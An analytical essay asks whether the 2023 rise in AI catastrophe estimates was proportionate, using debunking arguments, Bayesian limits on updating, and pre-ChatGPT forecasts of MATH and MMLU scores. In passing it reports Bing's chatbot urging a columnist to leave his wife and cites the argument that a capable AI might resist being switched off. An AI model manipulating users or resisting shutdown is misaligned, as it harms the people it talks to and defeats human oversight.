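# Did the 2023 rise in AI risk estimates match what forecasters had predicted about GPT-4-level systems?

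## What happened in 2023, and what is the charge against it?

In 2023 many people, including some of the best-known AI researchers, raised their estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The change followed OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and of GPT-4, a more capable model, on 14 March 2023. Critics replied that people had been frightened largely by the experience of talking to a fluent machine, and had little evidence for their new worry. Whether the critics were right depends largely on what people had expected such systems to do. A result gives people little reason to change their estimates if they predicted it, but it may give them good reason if it surprised them.

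In this report, a *catastrophe estimate* is a stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. An article in The Conversation reported the nickname "P(doom)" for it in 2023. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach some broad level of ability. A person's timeline can shorten without their catastrophe estimate rising, for example if they decide that human-level machines are ten years nearer but still think them harmless. An *update* is a change in the probability someone gives to a claim after learning something, and a *proportionate update* is about as large as the new evidence warrants, given what that person had expected.

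### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

ChatGPT is a language model, a program that produces text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI (2022) explained at the launch that it had taken a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year, and trained it further for conversation, using sample dialogues and people's rankings of its answers. The company released it as a free "research preview" and expected a modest audience. Willison (2023) quotes an account of a betting pool among employees on the number of users in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days. By January it had an estimated 100 million, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023).

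ChatGPT's underlying model could do little that earlier models could not, which is one of the most useful facts for the critics. John Schulman, who helped build ChatGPT, said in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that its raw abilities did not differ substantially from those of earlier models on standard benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions researchers use to score AI systems. He said people found it easier to access and use.

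In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, published a long conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Expectations for OpenAI's next model had grown so high that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, tried to lower them. In January he said people were "begging to be disappointed", in remarks that Fortune (2023) reprinted the day after GPT-4 came out.

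With GPT-4 the scores did move. *MMLU* is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 answered 86.4% of them correctly against 70.0% for GPT-3.5, and the best outside system, with tuning for the test, had managed 75.2%. On a set of short programming tasks the pass rate rose from 48.1% to 67.0%. The gains were uneven: on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, and on a mathematics contest for school pupils, GPT-4 did no better than its predecessor. (*MATH*, a separate benchmark of competition problems with free-form answers, will matter later, because forecasters had made predictions about it.)

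The most widely reported result was from a simulated bar exam, the American licensing test for lawyers. OpenAI placed GPT-4 around the top 10% of test-takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%, but this overstated GPT-4's performance. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises a later reanalysis by Martinez, who compared GPT-4 with more representative groups. He put it at the 68th percentile of people sitting the exam in July and, on the written parts, at the 15th percentile of qualified attorneys.

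Two public appeals followed. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, signed it on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Goudarzi (2023) reports that, at the time, more than 1,000 people had signed the March letter and more than 350 had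 signed the May statement.

Neither document contains a probability, so a signature on either is poor evidence of how likely the signer thought a catastrophe was, and even poorer evidence that the signer's estimate had changed. The March letter also covered propaganda and lost jobs. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt pointed out in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* that many of its signatories did not believe in an extinction risk at all. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, but a single poll doesn't show where opinion stood a year earlier.

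### The debunking charge

The *debunking charge* is the claim that the 2023 rise in AI risk estimates came from a psychological reaction to fluent chatbots and should therefore be given less weight. Its most forceful advocate is probably the roboticist Rodney Brooks. His essay *What Will Transformers Transform?*, written within days of GPT-4's release, argued that people "mistake performance for competence". When a person does one thing well, we can guess fairly reliably what else they can do. The same habit fails when we apply it to a program, because the program's competence may be extremely narrow. Many users had reported that GPT-4 felt qualitatively better, but Brooks thought this feeling was natural and not a particularly useful indicator, since people had reported the same thing in the 1990s about chess programs that could search slightly deeper than earlier ones. He listed more than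 twenty technologies since the 1960s, from theorem provers to Deep Blue, that had each seemed to be a sign of coming human-level AI, and concluded that the excitement over GPT exaggerated both "the utility and the threats". He also conceded that he might just be a grumpy old man matching patterns.

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar case before GPT-4 came out. In *AI risk, again*, a post of 3 March on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson (2023) observed that chatbots had "spooked a great many". He wrote that bursts of anxiety about automation had come roughly every three decades since the 1930s, each after an impressive demonstration, and that each had been mistaken. He added that a chatbot is especially unlike the self-improving agent with hidden intentions that worriers fear. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a co-winner of the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, made the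 point about language in 2024. According to TechSpot, he said that we take whoever can manipulate language to be smart, and he thinks language models show this to be an error.

Together, these points form an argument about what caused the alarm. People judge minds by how well they talk, which works among humans. Within weeks, OpenAI gave tens of millions of people a fluent chatbot, at a time when measured ability had hardly changed, and alarm followed. People would have been alarmed whether or not catastrophe had become more likely, so their alarm is not evidence about its likelihood. The argument doesn't settle how great the danger is. Someone who accepts it would return to the estimate they held in, say, October 2022, which for a few people was already high.

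The charge relies on three psychological tendencies. One is the *ELIZA effect*, people's readiness to see far more understanding than is warranted in words that a computer has strung together. *'The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers'* (Dillon, 2019) traces this definition to a 1995 book by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The effect is named after a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in 1966, which mostly turned users' own statements back at them as a therapist might. Weizenbaum found that brief exposure could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in *Anthropomorphism in AI*, Placani, 2024). By February 2023, Axios was partly attributing the excitement over generative AI to the effect (*ChatGPT's edge*).

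*Anthropomorphism* is the wider habit of ascribing human qualities to things that are not human, and conversation triggers it especially strongly. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which infants about a year old watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur that beeped in reply. When the box turned, the infants followed its "gaze" as they would a person's. The paper also cites research in which people saw more of a mind in ChatGPT after brief exposure to it. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues suspect, but have not shown, that experts are prone to the same effect.

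*Vividness* is the power of one striking, concrete episode to outweigh better but duller evidence. The standard example is Roose's conversation with Bing. Weiss-Blatt calls it a turning point in the coverage, and a column in China Daily (2026) still begins with it before accusing "AI doomers" of leaping to their conclusion.

All this is good evidence that people read too much into chatbots, but much weaker evidence about catastrophe estimates, which none of these experiments measured. Placani writes that anthropomorphism leads to "overblown fears and hopes", but this is a philosopher's argument, without data on either. Anthropomorphism could just as well make people less afraid of AI, since Weizenbaum's users confided in ELIZA and a person who feels at ease with a chatbot may fear AI less. The critics therefore need to explain why people who see a mind in AI would also see a threat. LeCun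 offered an explanation when he told the BBC, as Digital Trends reported, that fear of an AI takeover is "a projection of human nature on machines". On this view, people who see a mind in a machine also see a human appetite for dominance. That may be true of some people, but it is a conjecture about what they were thinking. A 2023 essay in The Conversation extended a version of it even to Hinton, who has given his own account of why he changed his mind.

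Schulman's remark about benchmarks is also weaker evidence than it seems. If ChatGPT was hardly more capable than earlier models, then those models were already remarkable, and most people had never heard of them. Someone who first heard of them in December 2022 was learning true information about what language models had been able to do for at least a year.

### A different accusation: fear as marketing

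People often confuse the debunking charge with the claim that companies promoted fear because it was profitable. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked on the day of the May statement whether the warning was a marketing ploy. *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, an essay in New Lines Magazine, suggested that predictions of doom keep men like Elon Musk in the press and bolster their image as visionaries, but allowed that they might mean what they say. Weiss-Blatt instead traces the half a billion dollars that donors in the effective altruism movement had given to work on extinction risk.

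These claims are about the motives of speakers and funders. The debunking charge is about how a person came to hold a belief, so it applies equally to someone sincere who has nothing to sell. A cynical executive may also happen to state a sound estimate. Evidence about money could settle the accusation of marketing without supporting or weakening the debunking charge.

### What would count against the charge

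The cleanest check is to compare the results with predictions written down before anyone could use the systems, because talking to a chatbot could not have influenced those predictions. If the forecasts fell well short of the results, they are written evidence of surprise that doesn't depend on how anyone felt in conversation. If they were about right, the results did not much surprise the forecasters, and a sharp rise in their catastrophe estimates afterwards would need another explanation, such as the one critics already offer.

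In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, Bommarito and Katz (2022) tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam in December 2022. The right answer was among the model's top two choices 71% of the time and among its top three 88% of the time. They inferred that a language model would soon pass that part. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulation of the whole exam, which was little news to anyone who had accepted their prediction.

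OpenAI made predictions of its own with a *scaling law*, a measured regularity that links a model's size, data and computing power to its prediction error. Its researchers fitted the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

to small models. Here C is the computing power spent on training, L is the error, a and b are constants that come from the fit (with b negative, so that error falls as computing grows), and c is the error that no amount of computing removes. Using models with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and shortly after its training run had begun, they predicted its final error with high accuracy. They did nearly as well in forecasting its pass rate on most groups of programming problems.

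However, an error rate does not show exactly what a model can do, and OpenAI conceded that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one task, for example, earlier models had got worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI also withheld the model's size and the computing power used to train it, so outsiders had to forecast without the scaling curve.

Evidence that people changed their minds in response to published results would also count against the charge. The March letter is a mixed example. Its footnote supports the statement that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" by citing OpenAI's technical report, which includes tables of scores, and a paper in which researchers described their own early experiments with GPT-4. Published results can mislead, as the bar exam ranking did, but a reanalysis can correct ordinary errors of that kind. The scores also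 improved more clearly than the experience of chatting did. When OpenAI had people compare answers to 5,214 user prompts without telling them which model had written which, they preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of the prompts, which is a clear preference but a much smaller difference than the exam tables suggest.

### Whose updates?

"The 2023 updates" covers at least four groups, and the evidence for judging them differs so much that each needs its own verdict. People who forecast benchmark scores had recorded numerical predictions. AI researchers had answered surveys before and after. Prominent individuals gave reasons for changing their minds that readers can assess. Most of the public had never made a forecast, so there is little to compare the results with, and the ELIZA effect could have influenced them most.

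LeCun made a similar distinction in an interview with The Hub (2023). He said the public sees "singular events of a product being made available", whereas researchers had experienced smaller surprises two or three years earlier. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, however, he conceded that how well language models worked had surprised people in the field, including him. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who helped lead the campaign for a pause, told The Hub that even three years earlier most AI researchers had thought machines were decades away from mastering language. Surveys that AI researchers completed before ChatGPT existed are a better guide to what the field expected than either man's memory.

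## How can earlier forecasts show whether a change of belief was too large?

Knowing what caused a belief does not tell us whether it is true. Someone may come to believe AI is dangerous because a chatbot unnerved them, and they may be right. But if the chatbot would have unnerved them just as much had AI been perfectly safe, their reaction gives them no reason for the belief. Philosophers have worked out fairly carefully when the cause of a belief undermines the reason for it in this way. Probability theory also limits how far an estimate may rise, depending on what the person expected beforehand.

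### When a cause discredits a belief

Every belief has causes, and most of them are harmless. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with his belief that a friend's baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. "You only believe that because you talked to a chatbot" is therefore not a criticism by itself, since talking to GPT-4 is also a way to observe what it can do.

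*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) sets out two premises that a critic needs to show that a person is not justified in holding a belief. The causal premise is that some process explains why the person holds the belief. The epistemic premise is that this process is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth. Tossing a coin to decide what to believe is off track, and so is the devotion of a mother who admires what her son does but would admire the opposite just as much.

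The causal premise is hard to establish. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. Kahane requires that the belief came from a process that doesn't track the truth, with no role for anything that does. He discusses a conjecture that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. If the disease merely drew Marx's attention to something he had independent reason to believe, it doesn't discredit the belief. A critic of the 2023 updates therefore has to show that fluency explains the rise so fully that test scores, arguments and expert warnings had almost no influence. This may well be true of some people, but it is a strong claim to make about everyone who changed their mind.

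Kahane also points out that debunking can work against both sides of a dispute. Before 2022, most people had never seen a machine hold a conversation, which would have kept them calm about AI whether or not the danger was real. Someone who accepts the debunking argument and returns to their October 2022 estimate may only be replacing one poorly supported number with another.

### Why the check has to be independent

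Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, imagines an experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and leave convinced that it works. The experimenters then email you to say that they hid subliminal cues in the video for half the participants, and that everyone in that half came to believe what the cues suggested. They can't tell you which half you were in. You might reply that pet therapy does work, as the data showed, so you must have been in the other half. Vavova thinks this is a terrible answer, because you would be relying on the judgement in doubt to show that it is sound. She argues that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. "Independent" here means independent of the belief itself and of the evidence and arguments that led you to it.

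Someone who became alarmed after using GPT-4 and tells critics "try it yourself and you'll see" is giving the pet-therapy reply. A 2021 forecast of how language models would score in 2023 is a much better answer, because it meets Vavova's independence condition.

Vavova's principle also applies to the critics. She contrasts a friend who says we might all be brains in vats with one who confesses to having tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put you in one. Only the confession calls for a change of belief, because it makes error probable rather than merely possible. Research on the ELIZA effect falls somewhere between the two, since it leaves open how often the effect changed anyone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

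She gives no formula for the size of the revision. One crude method is to average the old and new estimates. Suppose someone's estimate rose from 5% to 20%, and they think there is an even chance that fluency produced the whole rise. The average is 12.5%, so even a fairly serious suspicion of bias would leave their estimate well above 5%.

White is wary of asking for independent checks. Nobody can check all their own reasoning without relying on some of it, and he worries that the demand leads to general scepticism. Vavova replies that her principle requires people to revise their beliefs only when they have independent reason to suspect an error, and that they don't have to prove themselves reliable first. I don't need to settle this dispute here, because dated forecasts provide an independent check whether or not rationality requires one.

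### How much evidence a rise needs

Let H be the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe and E be what someone has learned. P(H) is the probability they gave to H beforehand, and P(H|E) is the probability they should give it once they know E. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, has a convenient form in terms of odds:

P(H|E) / P(not H|E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not H)]

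The odds form of Bayes' rule comes from writing the ordinary rule, P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E), once for H and once for not-H, and dividing the first by the second. P(E) cancels, leaving P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)]. The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

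A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4, so a person who moves from 5% to 20% multiplies their odds by 4.75. They must think that what they learned was nearly five times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. If a fluent chatbot would frighten people equally in both worlds, their fright has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change their odds. This is a reasonable way to express Kahane's "off track" in numbers.

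People rarely write down either of the probabilities in the likelihood ratio. They do sometimes write down P(E), the probability of the result itself, as people who forecast benchmark scores did. That is enough for a useful limit. By definition,

P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

and "H and E" cannot be more probable than H alone, so

P(H|E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

Someone who gave the evidence a probability of q can therefore multiply their belief by at most 1/q. A person who began at 5% could reach at most the following probabilities.

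| Probability given to the evidence beforehand | Largest possible multiple | Highest estimate, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 6.25% |
| 50% | 2 | 10% |
| 25% | 4 | 20% |
| 10% | 10 | 50% |
| 5% | 20 | 100% |

Under Bayes' rule, a person's probability of catastrophe can rise from 5% to 20% only if they had given the evidence they later saw a probability of 25% or less. The evidence multiplies their estimate by P(E|H) / P(E), where E is the evidence and H is catastrophe. For a fourfold rise, P(E) can be as high as 25% only if they thought the evidence was certain to appear in any world that ends in catastrophe. If they thought it 60% likely in such a world, P(E) must have been 15%.

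The ceiling can show that an update was too large, but an update within it may still be unreasonable. A fair coin lands heads ten times in a row about once in a thousand tries. The ceiling would allow anyone who saw this happen to raise their estimate of catastrophe a thousandfold, which would be absurd because coin flips have nothing to do with AI. Earlier forecasts can show how surprising fast progress was, but a separate argument is needed to show that such progress makes catastrophe more likely.

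### Everything the person learned

The ceiling is hard to apply in practice because E has to include everything the person learned between their two estimates, so a ceiling based on a single test score is rough and often too strict. Suppose a forecaster gave a 50% chance to a score at least as high as GPT-4's on some test. If the score were all she learned, her catastrophe estimate could at most double. But by June 2023 she would also have read about Bing's strange conversations, the race between Microsoft and Google, and the many eminent people who had signed a statement about extinction. If she had also given each of these three developments a 50% chance, and thought all four pieces of news were independent, the probability of everything she learned would be 6.25%, and the ceiling would rise from two times her earlier estimate to sixteen times.

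The ceiling can also be too high. Any six months become extremely improbable when described in enough detail, and the ceiling then allows almost any change of belief. The sensible remedy is to describe the evidence by how much it should worry someone, for example as "news at least this bad", but few people record a probability for that. Related pieces of news also overlap. If a famous researcher signed a letter purely because of GPT-4's scores, a reader who already knows the scores should count the signature for very little. If the researcher signed because a chatbot was eerily fluent, any flaw in that reason also weakens the signature as evidence.

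The probability q must also be the person's own. A tournament forecast limits what its forecasters could reasonably come to believe, but it doesn't limit what a newspaper reader could, since that reader may never have thought about language models and might have given GPT-4 a one-in-fifty chance.

### Carlsmith's argument about future beliefs

In May 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published an essay about this pattern, in which a new model comes out, people try it, and many who had not been worried about AI become much more worried. He thought this could make sense for people who had not expected AI to improve so quickly. He suspected that those who had expected it, himself included, were making a mistake.

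His argument uses a basic consequence of probability theory: your belief now must equal the average of the beliefs you expect to hold later, with each weighted by its probability. Suppose you think it 80% likely that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the probability of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your estimate today should then be

80% × 50% + 20% × 10% = 42%

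Carlsmith worries that people don't do this sum honestly. While GPT-6 is still far off, someone may predict that if it turns out scary smart, they will put the chance of catastrophe at only 20%, which gives an overall estimate of 18% today. Then the model arrives, just as they expected, and their estimate is 50%. In principle, this could cost them money. Before the release, they would happily agree to sell a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe for $30 if GPT-6 turned out scary smart, because they expected to value the ticket at $20 by then. They would actually think it worth $50.

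The inconsistency shows that something was wrong, but not which number. The 20% may have come from complacency, or the 50% from panic. In Carlsmith's example of panic, someone with a phobia of flying knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once they board, but they should not raise it now for that reason. On AI, though, he generally trusts his later self, who will have seen more. People who debunk the 2023 rise are claiming that it was a similar panic. I don't think the arithmetic supports either reading over the other, and people who use it only against the alarmed are assuming, without showing, that the higher estimate was the mistake.

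The rule about averages still allows you to predict the direction of your next update. If you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to open the newspaper, you can be 99% sure that your confidence will rise by one point. This is consistent with the rule because the 1% chance of a 99-point fall balances the likely rise. Similarly, a person with a low estimate of the chance of catastrophe should usually expect it to drift lower, just as someone who doubts that God exists should expect to go on seeing no miracles.

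But there are exceptions, and Carlsmith takes one from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile down the river will say so. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate of your chance of dying will rise to 10%. Many moderate views about AI have the same structure. Someone who thinks very capable AI is likely and carries a small risk should expect to grow more worried as it comes nearer.

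But seeing no sign can increase the worry only a little. In the boat example, it rises from 8% to 10%, a factor of 1.25, which is the most that evidence you thought 80% likely can raise a probability. The missing sign can't justify a jump to 50%, because you already thought you probably wouldn't see one.

Carlsmith also states that you should never think there is more than a 1/k chance that your belief will grow k-fold. If the chance of reaching k times your present belief p were r, your average future belief would be at least r × k × p. That average must equal p, so r can be at most 1/k. This limit holds whatever causes the rise, so nobody has to list everything they might learn.

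The limit is strictest for people with very low estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million, a number he later called too generous. Someone with that estimate should think there is at most one chance in 50,000 that they will ever reach even 1%. If they then see an impressive model and feel that 1% is about right, the change is consistent with their earlier estimate only if they had thought seeing such a model was nearly impossible. Likewise, anyone who is 99.99% certain of catastrophe should think it at most 1% likely that they will ever fall to 99%.

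### Can the size of the movement show overreaction?

Both limits require some knowledge of what a person expected. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) describes a test that needs only the record of the person's changing beliefs. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in a belief. *Uncertainty* is p(1 − p), where p is the belief, so it is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. A rational person's movement must, on average, equal the reduction in their uncertainty. Roughly, people should change their minds because they are learning, and learning should make them surer. Someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming surer is probably overreacting.

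The test applies to averages over everything that might have happened, but in 2023 each person saw only one outcome. A rise from 5% to 20% can therefore look like overreaction even if the person's beliefs were consistent. The movement is 0.15², or 0.0225, and uncertainty rises from 0.0475 to 0.16, so movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty by 0.135. Suppose the person had begun with a one-in-four chance of hearing news that would take them to 20% and a three-in-four chance of hearing news that would take them to zero. These beliefs are consistent, since a quarter of 20% is 5%. Had the reassuring news come, movement would have been 0.0025 and uncertainty would have fallen by 0.0475, leaving movement 0.045 below the reduction in uncertainty. The two differences cancel out on average, because a quarter of 0.135 equals three quarters of 0.045.

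For this reason, the test cannot show that one person's single change of belief was too large if the change was like the one in our example. In the 2019 working-paper version, Augenblick and Rabin note that a rational person will go from 5% to 100% at most 5% of the time, so one jump of that size would meet the usual statistical standard for rejecting rationality. A rise from 5% to 20% can happen up to 25% of the time, so it would not. For someone who starts at 5%, their simplest bound on total movement is 0.95, about forty times the movement in our example.

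The test becomes much more powerful with many changes of belief, and they suggest using it once total movement reaches about 3, which would take more than 130 rises from 5% to 20%. The test also needs independent observations. Surveying a few hundred people about AI in 2022 and again in 2023 would not provide them, because those people were all reacting to the same events. If the alarming news had a one-in-four chance of arriving, it arrived for everybody at once, so a thousand people who all moved from 5% to 20% provide little more evidence than one does.

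Anyone who reasons consistently from a mistaken view of the world will also pass the test. For example, someone who treats every odd chatbot reply as a sign of malice will look rational if they update their beliefs consistently with that assumption.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to a large sports-betting market and found that, after they filtered out what looked like trading noise, movement was close to the reduction in uncertainty. The predictions of an algorithm for baseball games moved slightly too little. Among more than 3,000 individual forecasters who made predictions about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, beliefs moved on average 20% more than the gain in certainty warranted, and forecasters who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Ordinary people seem to be far more erratic. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) found that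 in a nationally representative survey about wages, movement in people's expectations was 518% of the reduction in their uncertainty. Random errors in people's answers inflate such figures, though Brown and Chan's simulations suggest that errors alone are unlikely to account for theirs.

So some overreaction in 2023 would be unsurprising even if chatbots had no special effect on people's judgment. But *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If that holds for AI, people may have overreacted to ChatGPT, which was hardly more capable than its predecessors, and underreacted to GPT-4's scores. This is speculation, since none of the paper's data concerned AI, but it is a reason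 not to assume that every error in 2023 was toward too much alarm.

A person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe may also depend partly on which considerations they happen to be thinking about. Carlsmith reports that his own level of concern varies from day to day, and Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of their evidence in mind at once. If so, a person could give different estimates in two surveys a year apart without any lasting change of belief.

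### Arguments that people first meet in the news

I think one objection to the whole method is partly right. Bayes' rule describes an ideal reasoner who has already followed every argument to its end, which real people haven't done. Someone who read for the first time in April 2023 that a very capable system with a badly chosen goal might resist being switched off had met a new argument rather than a new fact about any machine, and if the argument is good, they were right to change their mind. They had never given a probability to meeting it, so there is no q from which to calculate a ceiling. ChatGPT would then have only drawn their attention to the subject, as Marx's skin disease did for him on the innocent reading.

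This is a good defence for people who were new to the subject, which in 2023 meant most of the public. It is weaker for an AI researcher who had known the arguments for a decade and found them unconvincing. That researcher must either point to new evidence or admit that their earlier estimate was careless. The defence also does not fully cover people who knew of a serious case they had not examined. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who puts the risk below one in a thousand and is waiting for a paper in a leading journal. If the sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that such a paper will appear, and that it would raise their estimate above 1%, then that possibility alone should put their estimate above one in a thousand today.

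Fear can also make a bad argument look good. Kahane distinguishes a person who goes looking for reasons and finds sound ones from a person whose bias also shapes the reasons. One test is whether the argument persuades people who read it before using a fluent chatbot, or who used one without being frightened. If it does, fear is probably not what made it convincing.

Carlsmith warns against taking old estimates too seriously. He imagines someone pressed into giving a probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10⁵⁰, and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. Their estimate has risen ten-billion-fold without any new evidence, but this doesn't matter, because the first number was never a considered belief. He advises people who find that an earlier estimate was far too low to say "oops" and move to the better one, even if this makes their past self look irrational. In such cases,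 we can still use earlier forecasts to work out how little of the rise the new systems' performance could justify. Whether the rest was justified depends on the argument that changed the person's mind, which others can assess without knowing what led the person to read it.

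## Did forecasters see GPT-4's test scores coming?

Forecasters in 2021 greatly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. They learned this in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, and several who forecast again that summer came close to the scores GPT-4 later made possible. Others, including some with excellent records on other subjects, still underestimated progress.

### The forecasts of 2021

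Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned the earliest useful forecasts in August 2021. One of his students had led the work on both benchmarks. Steinhardt recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and offered $5,000 in prizes per question. He asked them to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The forecasters assigned probabilities across the whole range of possible scores, so we can distinguish a score that missed their best guess from one they thought nearly impossible.

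The MATH benchmark looked very hard at the time. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* (2023), computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on its problems, while the best program scored about 7%. The benchmark's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and thought that if this continued, real progress would need better algorithms. On MMLU, OpenAI's GPT-3 had already scored 44%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

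| Benchmark | Best score when forecasters began | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% |

Both results were far out in the tail of the forecasts. The Hypermind forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would exceed even 20% on MATH.

Forecasters did better on two benchmarks that didn't involve language. Progress in recognising actions in short videos was somewhat faster than they expected. Progress in robustness, measured here by classifying small pictures altered to fool the program, was somewhat slower. So they had not underrated progress in every area of AI, and anyone alarmed by the language results should probably also note that AI systems were proving harder to make reliable than forecasters had expected.

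The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google model. Steinhardt dates its release to 30 June 2022, the day the question closed, and Planned Obsolescence dates it to the day before. Until then the best published score was about 7%, although Google's researchers mentioned an unpublished one of about 20%. If Google had waited another week, the official result would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly optimistic. The size of the miss on that date was therefore partly an accident of timing. But the same forecasters had predicted 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, so Minerva reached its score about three years earlier than they expected, and a week's delay would hardly have changed that. The MMLU miss doesn't depend on timing in this way, because DeepMind's Chinchilla had already reached 67.5% in March.

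Hypermind's software also contributed to the error by capping how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities, which made some of them look more certain than they were. Eli Lifland, a participant with a strong general forecasting record, later estimated a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval without the cap. He thought it 90% likely that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026, made with a tool that had no cap. Minerva's score of 50.3% in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

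It is harder to say what AI researchers expected in 2021, because hardly any of them wrote it down. Steinhardt is a partial exception. When the Hypermind figures came in, he was astonished that anyone expected 52% by 2025, and he wasn't sure the top of his own range would have included 50%. He believes most of his colleagues expected even less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes from his experiment that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress. For the experts in 2021, that conclusion rests on one professor's published reaction and his impression of his colleagues.

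### The forecasts made after Minerva

Steinhardt responded by making his own forecasts. He and his research group spent an hour on them, and he published the results on 17 July 2022 in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022). His reasoning shows how much a well-informed person could have worked out eight months before GPT-4 was released.

To forecast the MATH score, Steinhardt first looked at why Google's Minerva had done so well. Google had taken an existing language model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), trained it further on mathematical text, and had it write out its reasoning before answering. The model also attempted each problem many times, and Google took the most common answer, which alone added almost 17 points. A version with 62 billion parameters scored only 7 points lower. Much of the jump therefore came from methods that other people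 could copy and improve. Steinhardt listed several such improvements and estimated what each might add, which together suggested a score of about 71%. He also considered the trend. At their recent pace, scores would have reached 85% by June 2023, but progress on a new benchmark usually slows after an initial burst. He guessed that scores would rise 60% as fast, which again gave 71%.

For MMLU, he combined two existing results. Science and mathematics make up 19 of the 57 subjects, and on these Minerva scored 75.0% against Chinchilla's 54.9%. A model that matched Minerva there and Chinchilla everywhere else would gain

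(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

and so reach 74.2%. Other improvements that he could already foresee might add 5 points more. If he instead extended past progress at three quarters of its old speed, he got 85%. He also counted six record-setting language models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year, which implied an 18% chance that nobody would publish another in the following twelve months. He settled on a median of 82%.

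Steinhardt compared his numbers with those on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, and at Hypermind, which had opened a new round.

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, 17 July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus, same date | 74% | close to Steinhardt's |
| Hypermind, same date | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

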